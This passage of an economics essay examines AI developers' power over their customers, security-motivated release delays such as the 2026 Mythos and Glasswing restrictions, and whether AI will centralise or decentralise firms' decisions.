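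*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that no public evidence proves OpenAI trained its model on the pair's private work. The overlap may also have an innocent explanation, since Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. If OpenAI's later statement is right, the drafts from August came too late to matter. But outsiders can't check a closed model's training data, so they have to rely on the developer's account.

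Another mathematician, Andreas Thom, has a similar complaint. He and a colleague had worked on a problem in ChatGPT for months, and he later asked OpenAI whether their conversations had entered its training data or been available to the system that worked on OpenAI's proof. Notebookcheck reports that he got a one-line denial. He now considers it too broad because, in his view, it dealt only with direct access.

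Customers' contracts settle part of this. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, OpenAI says that by default it doesn't train on what enterprise customers enter, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. It is unclear which kind of account Buckmaster had. A large company's lawyers will check such terms before anyone uploads a secret, but a researcher or a two-person start-up may not.

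Privacy terms would not have prevented everything that happened here, because OpenAI itself said that a rumour was enough to start the project. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and the company said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas if a rumour can prompt a company to use that much computing power to pursue them. A developer can outspend almost any customer in this way, whether or not it has read the customer's prompts.

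### Ways to protect customers

A firm can protect itself by keeping a second supplier ready, though many firms still give most of their work to one model. If changing models would cost the start-up in the first example 4, it wouldn't build. If it could cut that switching cost to 1 by spending 0.5 to make its software work with two models, it would keep at least 6.5 and could go ahead. Common technical standards would make this cheaper, as Korinek and Vipra suggest. But a second supplier offers less protection if it also competes with the customer, and every leading developer now sells programming tools.

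An open-weight model that a firm runs on its own machines is a more dependable fallback, and it keeps the firm's prompts private. It can help even if the firm never uses it. If the start-up could earn 6 with an open-weight model instead of 8 with a closed one, the closed developer could take no more than 2 before the start-up switched, and the project would still cover its cost of 5. If the start-up could earn only 3 with the open-weight model, that option would not protect it. In late 2026, a coding firm could rely on Kimi K3.1 Pro as a fallback, but a firm selling very long scientific tasks could not.

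Long contracts can fix a price for years, but they are less useful when models become outdated within months. The contract would have to cover models that don't exist yet. It would also have to rule out slower answers or a worse version, which a court would find much harder to detect than a price increase. Cursor still had no right to Astra despite a custom contract and a relationship of nearly four years. European rules on switching cloud providers would not have helped either because, as Constantin notes, they protect only customers who choose to leave a supplier.

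Governments could instead require developers to treat customers alike. Korinek and Vipra compare this to American law on public utilities, which forbids unreasonable differences in price and service. They also mention the *essential facilities doctrine*, under which a monopolist must give competitors access to something they can't do without. Bell's standard licences for the transistor are an encouraging precedent.

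A developer can charge everyone the same price for its model and still put rivals at a disadvantage. Suppose it charges 6, including to its own application division, and the model costs 1 to run. Any application also costs another 3 to provide. If the developer sells its application for 8, a rival that matches this price loses 1 on each sale, while the developer earns 4. A regulator would have to compare the developer's retail price with its fee and check that its own division doesn't get new models sooner. The rule would need exceptions for customers who break their contracts or pose a security risk, and the Cursor case shows how hard it would be to judge when those exceptions apply.

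A government could also separate a developer's businesses. The mildest version keeps customers' data away from the teams that build competing products. Amazon accepted such a rule in 2022, when it promised the European Commission not to use independent sellers' private data in its own retail business. This kind of rule addresses the worry about customers' prompts, though outsiders would need to audit compliance. It does not prevent a developer from refusing to supply a competitor.

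Forbidding developers to sell applications would remove their motive for foreclosure, and the rise in patenting after AT&T's breakup offers some support for such a ban. But a ban would also end the gains from designing a model and its application together, and Claude Code's advantage over competing tools suggests these may be large. While three developers compete closely and open-weight models follow within months, a ban would probably do more harm than good. It would make more sense if one developer pulled so far ahead that its customers had no alternative model.

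## Delaying or limiting release for security

A developer can harm a competing start-up by refusing to sell to it, but refusing a customer can also protect people who aren't customers. Suppose a criminal pays $1,000 to use a model and breaks into a hospital's network, doing $10 million of damage. Economists call that damage an *external cost* because neither the criminal nor the developer pays for it. The price therefore gives neither of them a reason to call off the sale.

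The best economic case for letting a developer control access to its model is that it can refuse or delay dangerous uses before anyone gets hurt, which nobody can do once the weights are public. Courts could make developers pay for harm afterwards, but investigators may not be able to prove which model an attacker used, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

### What a delay saves and what it costs

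Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model is worth $2 billion a month more to its users than the best model they have now. If the developer releases it to everyone at once, the expected damage from attacks is $20 billion (for example, a 10% chance of losing $200 billion). During a delay, selected defenders use the model to find and fix weak points in important software. The table shows the result, in billions of dollars, if they remove 20% or 5% of the remaining expected damage each month.

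| Months of delay | Value of use forgone | Damage avoided, fast repairs | Net gain | Damage avoided, slow repairs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.8 | 3.8 | 3.7 | −4.3 |
| 6 | 12 | 14.8 | 2.8 | 5.3 | −6.7 |

If repairs are fast, the best delay is four months, because a fifth month would save only $1.6 billion, less than it would cost. If repairs are slow, even a one-month delay costs more than it saves. Whether to delay release therefore depends on how quickly defenders make repairs as well as on how dangerous the model is.

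The developer might not make the choice that is best for society. If it would earn $500 million a month from the model and pay 2% of any damage, a month's delay would save it at most $80 million, so releasing the model immediately would be more profitable. It might still wait to protect its reputation or avoid regulation.

The table leaves out that defenders with early access get some use from the model during the delay, which reduces the loss from waiting. It also leaves out that other firms have to postpone products they would have built on the model, which increases the loss. The table also assumes that attackers can't get an equally capable model elsewhere. If they can after two months, a delay longer than that mostly hurts legitimate users.

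### Going slowly when nobody knows the danger

In that example, everyone knows the odds. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology when nobody yet knows whether it is dangerous. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. A sector should adopt the new technology once

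α*Q*(N) − *Q*(O) > μλη × [*Q*(O)/(ρ − *g*(O)) + (δ − α)*Q*(N)/(ρ − *g*(N))]

The left side is the extra output from adopting now. *Q*(N) and *Q*(O) are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the rate at which a disaster would then occur, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The term in brackets is the loss from being stuck with the new technology, which equals the output of the old technology plus the amount by which damage (δ) exceeds the new technology's output. The growth rates *g* and the discount rate ρ convert future losses to present values.

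Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, an average wait of 20 years for the disaster if it is, and a 50% chance of being stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Their formula then gives these dates:

| Growth advantage of the new technology | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 percentage points a year | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 |
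| 1.8 percentage points a year | year 9 | year 48 | year 59 |

The faster-growing technology takes longer to reach every sector. Its possible damage grows with its abilities, and when growth is very high, a short delay gives up only a small part of the long-run benefit.

These long waits depend heavily on how quickly people learn. If a dangerous technology caused its disaster after an average of two years instead of 20, full adoption would take about 12 or 13 years. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover problems mainly through use, they learn much less by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that rules preventing misuse could also justify faster adoption. In their model, a single planner decides for the whole economy, so nobody can get the technology from another supplier.

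Without regulation, firms in this model adopt too early because they ignore part of the damage they might do to others. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but the government would have to know a great deal about each one. A simpler policy is to let low-risk sectors adopt freely and make high-risk ones wait. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) drops the assumption that the regulator knows how firms learn, and recommends a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experiments. Both approaches let some use go ahead while the riskiest waits, so neither supports withholding an entire AI model from everyone.

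### The restrictions of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but didn't release it publicly, because it thought nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Through Project Glasswing, selected organisations used the model to look for flaws in important software. They paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Anthropic set aside $100 million in free credits. About 50 partners took part at first. By early June, more than 200 companies and governments had access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

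On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its safeguards passed risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected the safeguards to divert some legitimate security work as well.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Officials feared that hostile users could get around Fable's protections. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

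In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test future frontier models before release.

OpenAI also limited access, giving vetted security researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards and offering GPT-5.6 in a limited preview. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access.

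### Did defenders use their head start?

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The update also reports that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. It is harder to establish how many of those the partners have repaired, because companies often fix their own software without announcing it.

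The public record is better for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of the flaws it has reported to maintainers, and Openwall (2026) preserves the figures from May.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The security firm VulnCheck drew a harsher conclusion from the same records. Its report, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed, 15 more than in early September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

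KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains most of the difference between the two counts. The count of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic, while the count of 217 includes only the entries that Anthropic's ledger labels as fixed. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain its tone. Even by the higher count, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch.

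The main bottleneck was human review. By October, Anthropic's models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but its reviewers had checked only about 6,000, according to the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Others received unchecked reports and had to sort them themselves. Of the 34 published reports that VulnCheck examined, the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 and rated six as minor. Nine were still awaiting a decision.

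AI can write patches too, but not reliably. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two frontier models to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route of attack without changing how the software behaved. They might do better on easier flaws.

Claude Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview but available to any enterprise customer, and it did well by comparison. Companies used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were fixing their own code, which is faster than waiting for a volunteer to fix a reported flaw. This suggests that having many people able and willing to make repairs can matter more than giving a few defenders the strongest model.

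It is also uncertain how much the restrictions kept from attackers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) criticises Anthropic for withholding details and denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about Mythos, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models already on sale. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly listed flaws it could trace to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or secrecy and early repairs may have prevented attacks.

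Restricting the best closed model does little against attackers who use other models. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to others. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency found nothing new in their methods and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

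### What people lose when access stops

The June suspension lasted 18 days. Customers lost the difference in value between Fable 5 and the best model they could still use, such as Opus 4.8. If that difference were worth $2 billion a month, an invented figure, the loss would be about $1.2 billion. The actual loss may have been small, because Fable had been on sale for only three days and few firms could have reorganised their work around it. The same order a year later could do far more damage. Firms that expect another order also have a reason not to rely on any single model, even if the government never issues one.

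Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns, and Italians regained access four weeks later. Economists tried to measure the effect of the interruption by using public GitHub records to compare programmers in Italy with those in nearby countries, but they reached conflicting results.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
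|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers studied | over 8,000 | over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Period of the main result | 2 working days | 4 working days | 4 weeks |
| Main effect of the ban | about 50% fewer software releases, only among users who listed an organisation | no clear change in output | 6.4% less output |
| Less experienced programmers | no clear change in releases | about 10% more likely to be active | 15.2% less output |
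| More experienced programmers | fewer releases | fewer reported problems closed | no clear change in output |

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reports a 50% fall in programmers' releases. This is the most dramatic figure in the evidence but the least useful, because only 2.4% of the programmers released anything on a typical day. The fall disappeared within days, and broader measures of their work showed no clear change.

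The same two economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Using a larger sample, they found that less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT and had more of their proposed changes accepted by projects. ChatGPT may have given these programmers wrong answers that they couldn't recognise as wrong, or it may have distracted them.

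Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for beginners and attribute the difference to having studied a longer period. That can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a drop of about 8% in the first week alone. The studies also used different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a programmer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each one did in a week. A programmer who worked on more days but produced less could therefore show a gain on the first measure and a drop on the second.

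Bonabi and colleagues also found that programmers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, though the evidence for this is weaker. If this finding is right, losing access can slow learning as well as current work.

None of these percentages is a good forecast of the effect of losing access to a frontier model in 2026. Losing Fable 5 could have a larger effect, because it can do far more than ChatGPT could in 2023. But Fable's users could fall back on a fairly strong model from the same company. Some Italians also got around the ban by disguising their location, so the studies may understate the effect of a complete loss of access.

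### Scarce access and powerful gatekeepers

Temporary restrictions could become permanent. In *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht predicts that access to the best models will become scarce. Developers will hold back dangerous models and restrict customers who might distil them. They will also lack the chips to serve everyone who wants the newest model. Once the US government controls who gets a model, it may use that power in trade disputes and other matters unrelated to safety. Leicht expects national security agencies and trusted American firms to get new models first, while start-ups and foreign customers wait months for a limited version.

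He thinks this would harm innovation, because people discover what AI is good for by trying it. His proposed remedies are more data centres, better defences against misuse, and agreements in which other countries host American data centres in return for guaranteed access.

Events in the rest of 2026 support part of his prediction. The June order showed that a government could cut off foreign customers overnight, and OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra to selected customers first. But Fable 5 was available again within three weeks, and by late November anyone who paid could use GPT-6.2 Astra. A shortage of chips would also limit access to open-weight models, even though nobody controls who can use them.

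The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. A government can use safety reviews and export controls to punish a developer it dislikes. This worry had some basis, because the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Countries that fear losing access to American models may also turn to Chinese ones.

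Developers that limit access to a model can also affect competition among their customers. Axios describes security companies lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A company that gets a much better model than its competitors may win business because of the developer's choice rather than its own skill. Publishing the criteria for access and letting rejected applicants appeal would reduce this problem, though reviewing appeals takes time.

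Stimson favours spending money on repairing software and strengthening defences over restricting access to models, though it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The two approaches can work together, since a delay is most useful when defenders use it to make repairs, but it achieves little if there are too few people to make them.

### How long a restriction can work

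Nine weeks passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the general release of Fable 5. Barry estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about six to seven months in hacking and defending software, and Stimson cites a general lag of six to nine months. Anthropic's delay therefore probably ended well before attackers could download an equally capable model. The protection still depended on other closed developers being just as careful, because one unrestricted release would have ended it early.

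If Barry's estimate applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar hacking abilities would have arrived between early October and early November. Keeping the closed model from the public after that would have hindered legitimate users more than it hindered attackers. Restricting access can delay followers a little by making distillation harder, but they have other ways to catch up.

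Near the end of that period, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. Hiring more people to check reports and write patches would probably have prevented more damage than keeping Fable 5 from the public for a few more months.

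## Where decisions are made when knowledge can be copied

A developer that chooses who gets a model first is deciding for customers whose work it mostly doesn't know. Friedrich Hayek thought any central decision-maker would have this problem. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. People on the spot know these things but can't send them to a planner as statistics, because statistics lump together items that differ in location, quality and other details that may matter for the decision.

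These circumstances also keep changing, so the facts a planner gathers soon go out of date. Hayek concluded that the people nearest the change should decide. They still need some information about the rest of the economy, and they can get much of it from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why the price rose.

Hayek wrote that planning a whole economy requires either giving a central authority the scattered knowledge or giving individuals the extra information they need to fit their plans together. Firms face a similar choice, and AI could help with either approach.

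### Who should own the café?

Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig expect AI that can do all human cognitive work to help central decision-makers more than local ones. The model in their *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. All three make investments that no contract can specify, such as a manager's effort to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They bargain over the proceeds afterwards, so each one's reward for investing depends partly on what they could earn without the others, which depends on who owns the cafés.

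The model divides the proceeds by the *Shapley value*, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join. Let *A* be what a manager's extra effort adds when all three work together, and *B* what it adds when only that manager and headquarters work together, with one café. If local knowledge can be transferred, the manager's reward for the effort is

*A*/3 + λ*B*/6 if headquarters owns both cafés

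*A*/3 + *B*/6 + α*B*/2 if each manager owns one

The *coordination multiplier* λ, which is at least 1, measures how much more the effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés. *Local autonomy* α, which is between 0 and 1, is the share of *B* that the manager could produce alone. A manager who doesn't own the café can produce nothing alone, so the last term appears only under local ownership.

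Central ownership is better whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α. For example, if a manager could do 20% as well alone, central ownership is better when coordination makes the manager's effort more than 60% more productive. It can also be better at a lower λ, because headquarters invests more when it owns the cafés.

The result changes if headquarters can't learn what the managers know. A headquarters that owns both cafés but has the cooperation of only one manager can't make good use of the second café, so the multiplier disappears from the first formula. The manager's reward under central ownership is then only *A*/3 + *B*/6, while headquarters has the same incentive to invest whoever owns the cafés. The managers should therefore own them, which is Hayek's argument restated as a rule about ownership.

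Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI will make far more local knowledge transferable. A model can learn from sales records, and from transcripts of how experienced employees do their jobs, even when those employees couldn't explain their methods. But transferable knowledge doesn't always favour headquarters. In a simpler version with one entrepreneur, which Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) presented at a workshop, the better owner depends on whose investment matters more. (Their slides list OpenAI as one of Hitzig's affiliations.)

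### How much headquarters can handle

A headquarters that has all the knowledge may still be unable to think about every café at once. Suppose there are *N* managers and headquarters can process information about *K* cafés. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten managers and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 2.49 if headquarters can handle five cafés and 1.24 if it can handle all ten. The table gives the thresholds for other values of α.

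| Local autonomy, α | Two cafés, headquarters handles both | Ten cafés, headquarters handles five | Ten cafés, headquarters handles all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 2.49 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 3.22 | 1.61 |
| 0.8 | 3.40 | 3.96 | 1.98 |

Processing capacity matters this much partly because the formula compares owning every café with owning none. A headquarters that can handle five cafés would do better to own those five and leave the rest to their managers. By the same reasoning, the threshold for those five would stay at about 1.24. As its capacity grew, headquarters would then take over cafés a few at a time, as the workshop slides describe.

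The multiplier also doesn't depend on how many cafés headquarters coordinates. The model has no rival chains, so it can't show whether a larger chain would use its position to charge more.

### Cookies, Walmart and factory data

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mostly from retailing. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each store when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. The company's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said store managers were there to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and managers at headquarters came to decide what each store would stock and how much.

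Retailing has also become more concentrated. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four-firm concentration ratio in American retail, which measures the four largest firms' share of sales, rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017.

All of this began long before advanced AI, and most of it was over before ChatGPT appeared. It shows that cheaper information can help a headquarters take decisions away from its stores, but not what happens when the owner of a single shop can also use a very capable model. Sales figures are also weak evidence about who decides, since a large chain can leave many decisions to its store managers.

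*Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture* looks at decisions more directly, in a study of more than 25,000 American factories. Between 2010 and 2015, many more factories began using data to make predictions. Headquarters usually decided which data to collect, and factories where it did so had less say over other decisions. Predictive tools were most common in stable industries, where Hayek would have expected planning to be easiest. The study can't rule out that firms already moving decisions to headquarters were more eager to buy the tools.

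### Where local decisions would survive

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge several limits to centralisation. One is that AI learns common patterns more easily than rare ones, so a person on the spot may still handle an unusual case better. They expect this advantage to shrink as models improve.

Delay is a more permanent limit. A rover on Mars has to steer itself because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which a wider view of a system improves coordination but is older by the time it reaches the centre. This matters for trading shares or flying drones. Delay is a weaker reason to keep decisions local in ordinary business, where a café, for example, can usually wait a few seconds for an answer from headquarters.

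Contracts remain incomplete even between machines because nobody can list every situation in advance, so a local AI agent may need authority to act when something unexpected happens. Privacy and competition laws can prevent a company from pooling data or buying its rivals, and people may prefer a human judge, pilot or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that local decisions may work better during upheaval, which could include the years when firms are adopting AI.

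They are less convinced that AI will help people at the edges of an organisation as much as it helps the centre, partly because single AI agents had often done better than groups of agents. That evidence is now weaker, since about 10,000 agents working together found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in 2026. But one company directed all of them, so a system with many agents can still be highly centralised.

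### Knowledge can flow outward too

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the economist Avi Goldfarb questions which way knowledge will move. He points out that a franchise's headquarters also has plenty of knowledge that is hard to explain, such as how to handle marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. If AI can copy what headquarters knows, a restaurant owner may no longer need the franchise.

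Goldfarb adds that AI gives individuals abilities that only large organisations used to have. An independent restaurant could forecast demand and manage its stock as well as a chain does. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on an innovation task. He also expects access to spread quickly, as it did with personal computers and the internet, provided that several developers keep competing. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI. Goldfarb accepts that decentralisation could also do harm, since it would spread the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

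Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that headquarters' knowledge can spread to local sites, but reply that the gains from coordination will still favour central control where local decisions depend heavily on one another. In their formula, the strength of this argument varies greatly with α, which measures how well local owners can do alone. If AI let the owners of two cafés do 80% as well alone, instead of 20%, the multiplier needed to justify central ownership would rise from 1.6 to 3.4.

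Coordination may not require ownership either. Shopify and Amazon's marketplace supply payments, logistics and sales data to many small sellers, who still choose their own products and prices. In the café model, the coordination gain comes from headquarters owning both cafés. If a platform could provide the same gain by contract, that reason for central ownership would disappear. The sellers would then depend on the platform, which, like any powerful supplier, could demand better terms once they relied on it (the hold-up problem).

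Some earlier technologies moved decisions down to local staff, and others moved them up to headquarters. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) contrast nurses with ambassadors. Better information lets a nurse diagnose problems that once needed a doctor, while an ambassador who can reach the capital at any time has to ask for instructions. In a study of American and European manufacturers, they found that plant managers had more authority where software gave them direct access to data on orders, stocks and machine failures, and less where an internal network made it easier to consult headquarters.

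Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern when they used only differences in technology that came from outside the firm, such as its distance from the German town where the leading vendor of the plant software began. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose because managers who already had more authority bought different software. AI can do the jobs of both technologies, by answering a plant manager's question or by sending headquarters a summary of everything the plant did that day. Its effect on authority will therefore depend a good deal on how firms use it.

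### Who holds the data

Even if every firm can use the same model, some will have far more internal data to give it. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that this data could be what sets a firm apart when all firms have access to very capable AI.

Suppose 5% of customers buy a new pastry. A café that serves 400 people can estimate that figure to within about two percentage points, and a chain of 100 such cafés can estimate it to within about 0.2 points. The chain can therefore distinguish a pastry that 5% of customers buy from one that 6% buy, but the single café can't. The chain can also test dozens of pastries at once. The independent owner may still know that a school is opening across the street, but if the chain learns such things from its cameras and sales records, the owner's advantage shrinks.

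The person who gathers local knowledge may not be the one who benefits from it. Chatterji and colleagues note that copying a model's weights to another machine transfers what the model has learned, without anyone having to explain it. A franchise could train a model on the work of its best managers and run it in every branch. The managers would have less reason to learn anything new if they expected headquarters to copy it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry about a similar effect on education in general.

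Rules on data can change this. If a franchisee could take years of sales records and customer histories to another supplier, leaving the chain would be easier and α would be higher. A model that the franchisee could keep running would help in the same way, though a rented model that headquarters or the developer could withdraw would help much less. Even a downloadable model is of limited use to a franchisee whose records all belong to the chain, so distributed access to AI favours local decisions most when it comes with control over the data.

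Owning a business and its data doesn't guarantee control over its decisions. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between *formal authority*, the right to decide, and *real authority*, which goes to whoever controls the information. A manager who always picks from a model's list of three options has formal authority, but the model has already excluded every other option. If thousands of independent firms choose from similar lists, the economy may lose some of the benefit of many separate attempts.

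### Fewer layers of management

Companies have been cutting management layers. In a survey of 15,000 people by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, about 41% of employees said their company had done so in the previous year (Fortune, 2026). *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) cites a study by Ewens and Giroud of more than 3,100 listed American firms, which found that firms had fewer management layers after adopting AI.

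Cutting management layers doesn't necessarily give workers more say. If a company removes its regional managers, their decisions can move down to the branches or up to headquarters, and neither the survey nor a count of layers shows which happened.

In Farach's model, the process may stop before everyone reports to one boss. AI reduces the time a manager spends on routine coordination, but some important decisions about each worker's tasks still need the manager. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each worker takes up 10% of a manager's time, 8% for routine coordination and 2% for decisions AI can't take over. The manager can supervise ten people at first. If AI removes three quarters of the routine work, the number rises to 25, and if it removes all of it, the number reaches its limit of 50. A firm with 10,000 workers would go from four layers of management to three and stay there. If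 AI could also make the remaining decisions, there would be no such limit. Farach, who works at Microsoft, acknowledges that nobody knows how much of a manager's work in real firms AI can't take over.

*Skill Deprioritization* hints that such a remainder exists. After generative AI appeared, firms emphasised some organising skills less, but demand for people who can allocate tasks and resolve conflicts held up better. The change grew stronger after GPT-4 came out, so newer models may have reduced the remainder further.

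### Small firms and one-person firms

New firms are getting smaller, which fits Goldfarb's view better. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses registrations of more than 12 million Chinese firms from 2021 to 2024 to compare small areas of the same city with and without a record of AI patents. After ChatGPT's release, the areas with AI patents gained about 51,000 extra new firms a quarter, or 6% of all new firms in China. Small firms accounted for the entire increase, while the number of new large firms fell. Founding teams shrank, and more founders were new to business.

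The 6% figure is based on the assumption that areas without AI patents were unaffected. If some founders registered in one part of a city instead of another, the national gain was smaller. But the shift towards small firms is consistent with the American evidence on start-ups. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning found that start-ups built around AI employed about 25% fewer people than their peers and had similar or higher valuations. Valuations reflect what investors expect, so they are weaker evidence that these firms produce as much.

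People working alone have launched many more products, but they haven't displaced teams among the most successful ones. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) studied 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where users vote on new technology products. By 2025, launches by individuals had grown nearly 90% more than launches by teams. Yet teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 50% to 53% after ChatGPT appeared, and teams of five or more gained the most.

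Launch-day votes on Product Hunt are a rough measure of quality, and a larger team may have more friends to vote for it. Still, teams there could use AI too, and they kept their lead over individuals. This limits what we can conclude from the experiment that Goldfarb cites, in which individuals with AI matched teams without it. That experiment also included teams with AI, and Kim and colleagues cite it as a sign that teams may be better placed than individuals to benefit from AI.

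Individuals also abandoned most of the products they launched, with about 97% receiving no update on the site within a year, up from 95%. This is not necessarily a bad sign for innovation, because experiments that take few resources should often fail. Solo founders also combined product features in more unusual ways than before. This change was about 4% larger for them than for teams, though it faded over time.

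OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted a one-person, billion-dollar company, which both sides of the debate can cite in support of their view. Goldfarb sees an individual competing with large corporations, while Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see one person making decisions that would once have been spread across a large staff. If thousands of such companies compete, an economy could have more independent decision-makers even as each company becomes more centralised, but it would have fewer if only a few succeed. The Chinese and American figures on new firms point towards the first outcome, but they count firms when they start, and it will take years to see how many survive and grow.

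## When AI can do nearly all cognitive work

An AI system has *general capability* if it can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Such a system could choose a product, build it and run the company, whereas today even a one-person company needs a person to decide what to make. Much of the case for distributed access depends on what outside firms know and invent, but a developer with such a system might not need those firms.

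### Which earlier arguments weaken

The argument from complementary inventions weakens the most. So far, developers have largely left it to customers to find uses for AI in shipyards, law offices and seed laboratories. A developer with a generally capable model could use its own agents to do this. It would also avoid the standoff between maker and users that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described. In the earlier example, an upgrade that was worth 300 and cost 250 in all could fail because the developer and the application firms had to share the gain. A developer that made all 100 applications itself would go ahead with the upgrade, because it would collect the full 300 and spend 250.

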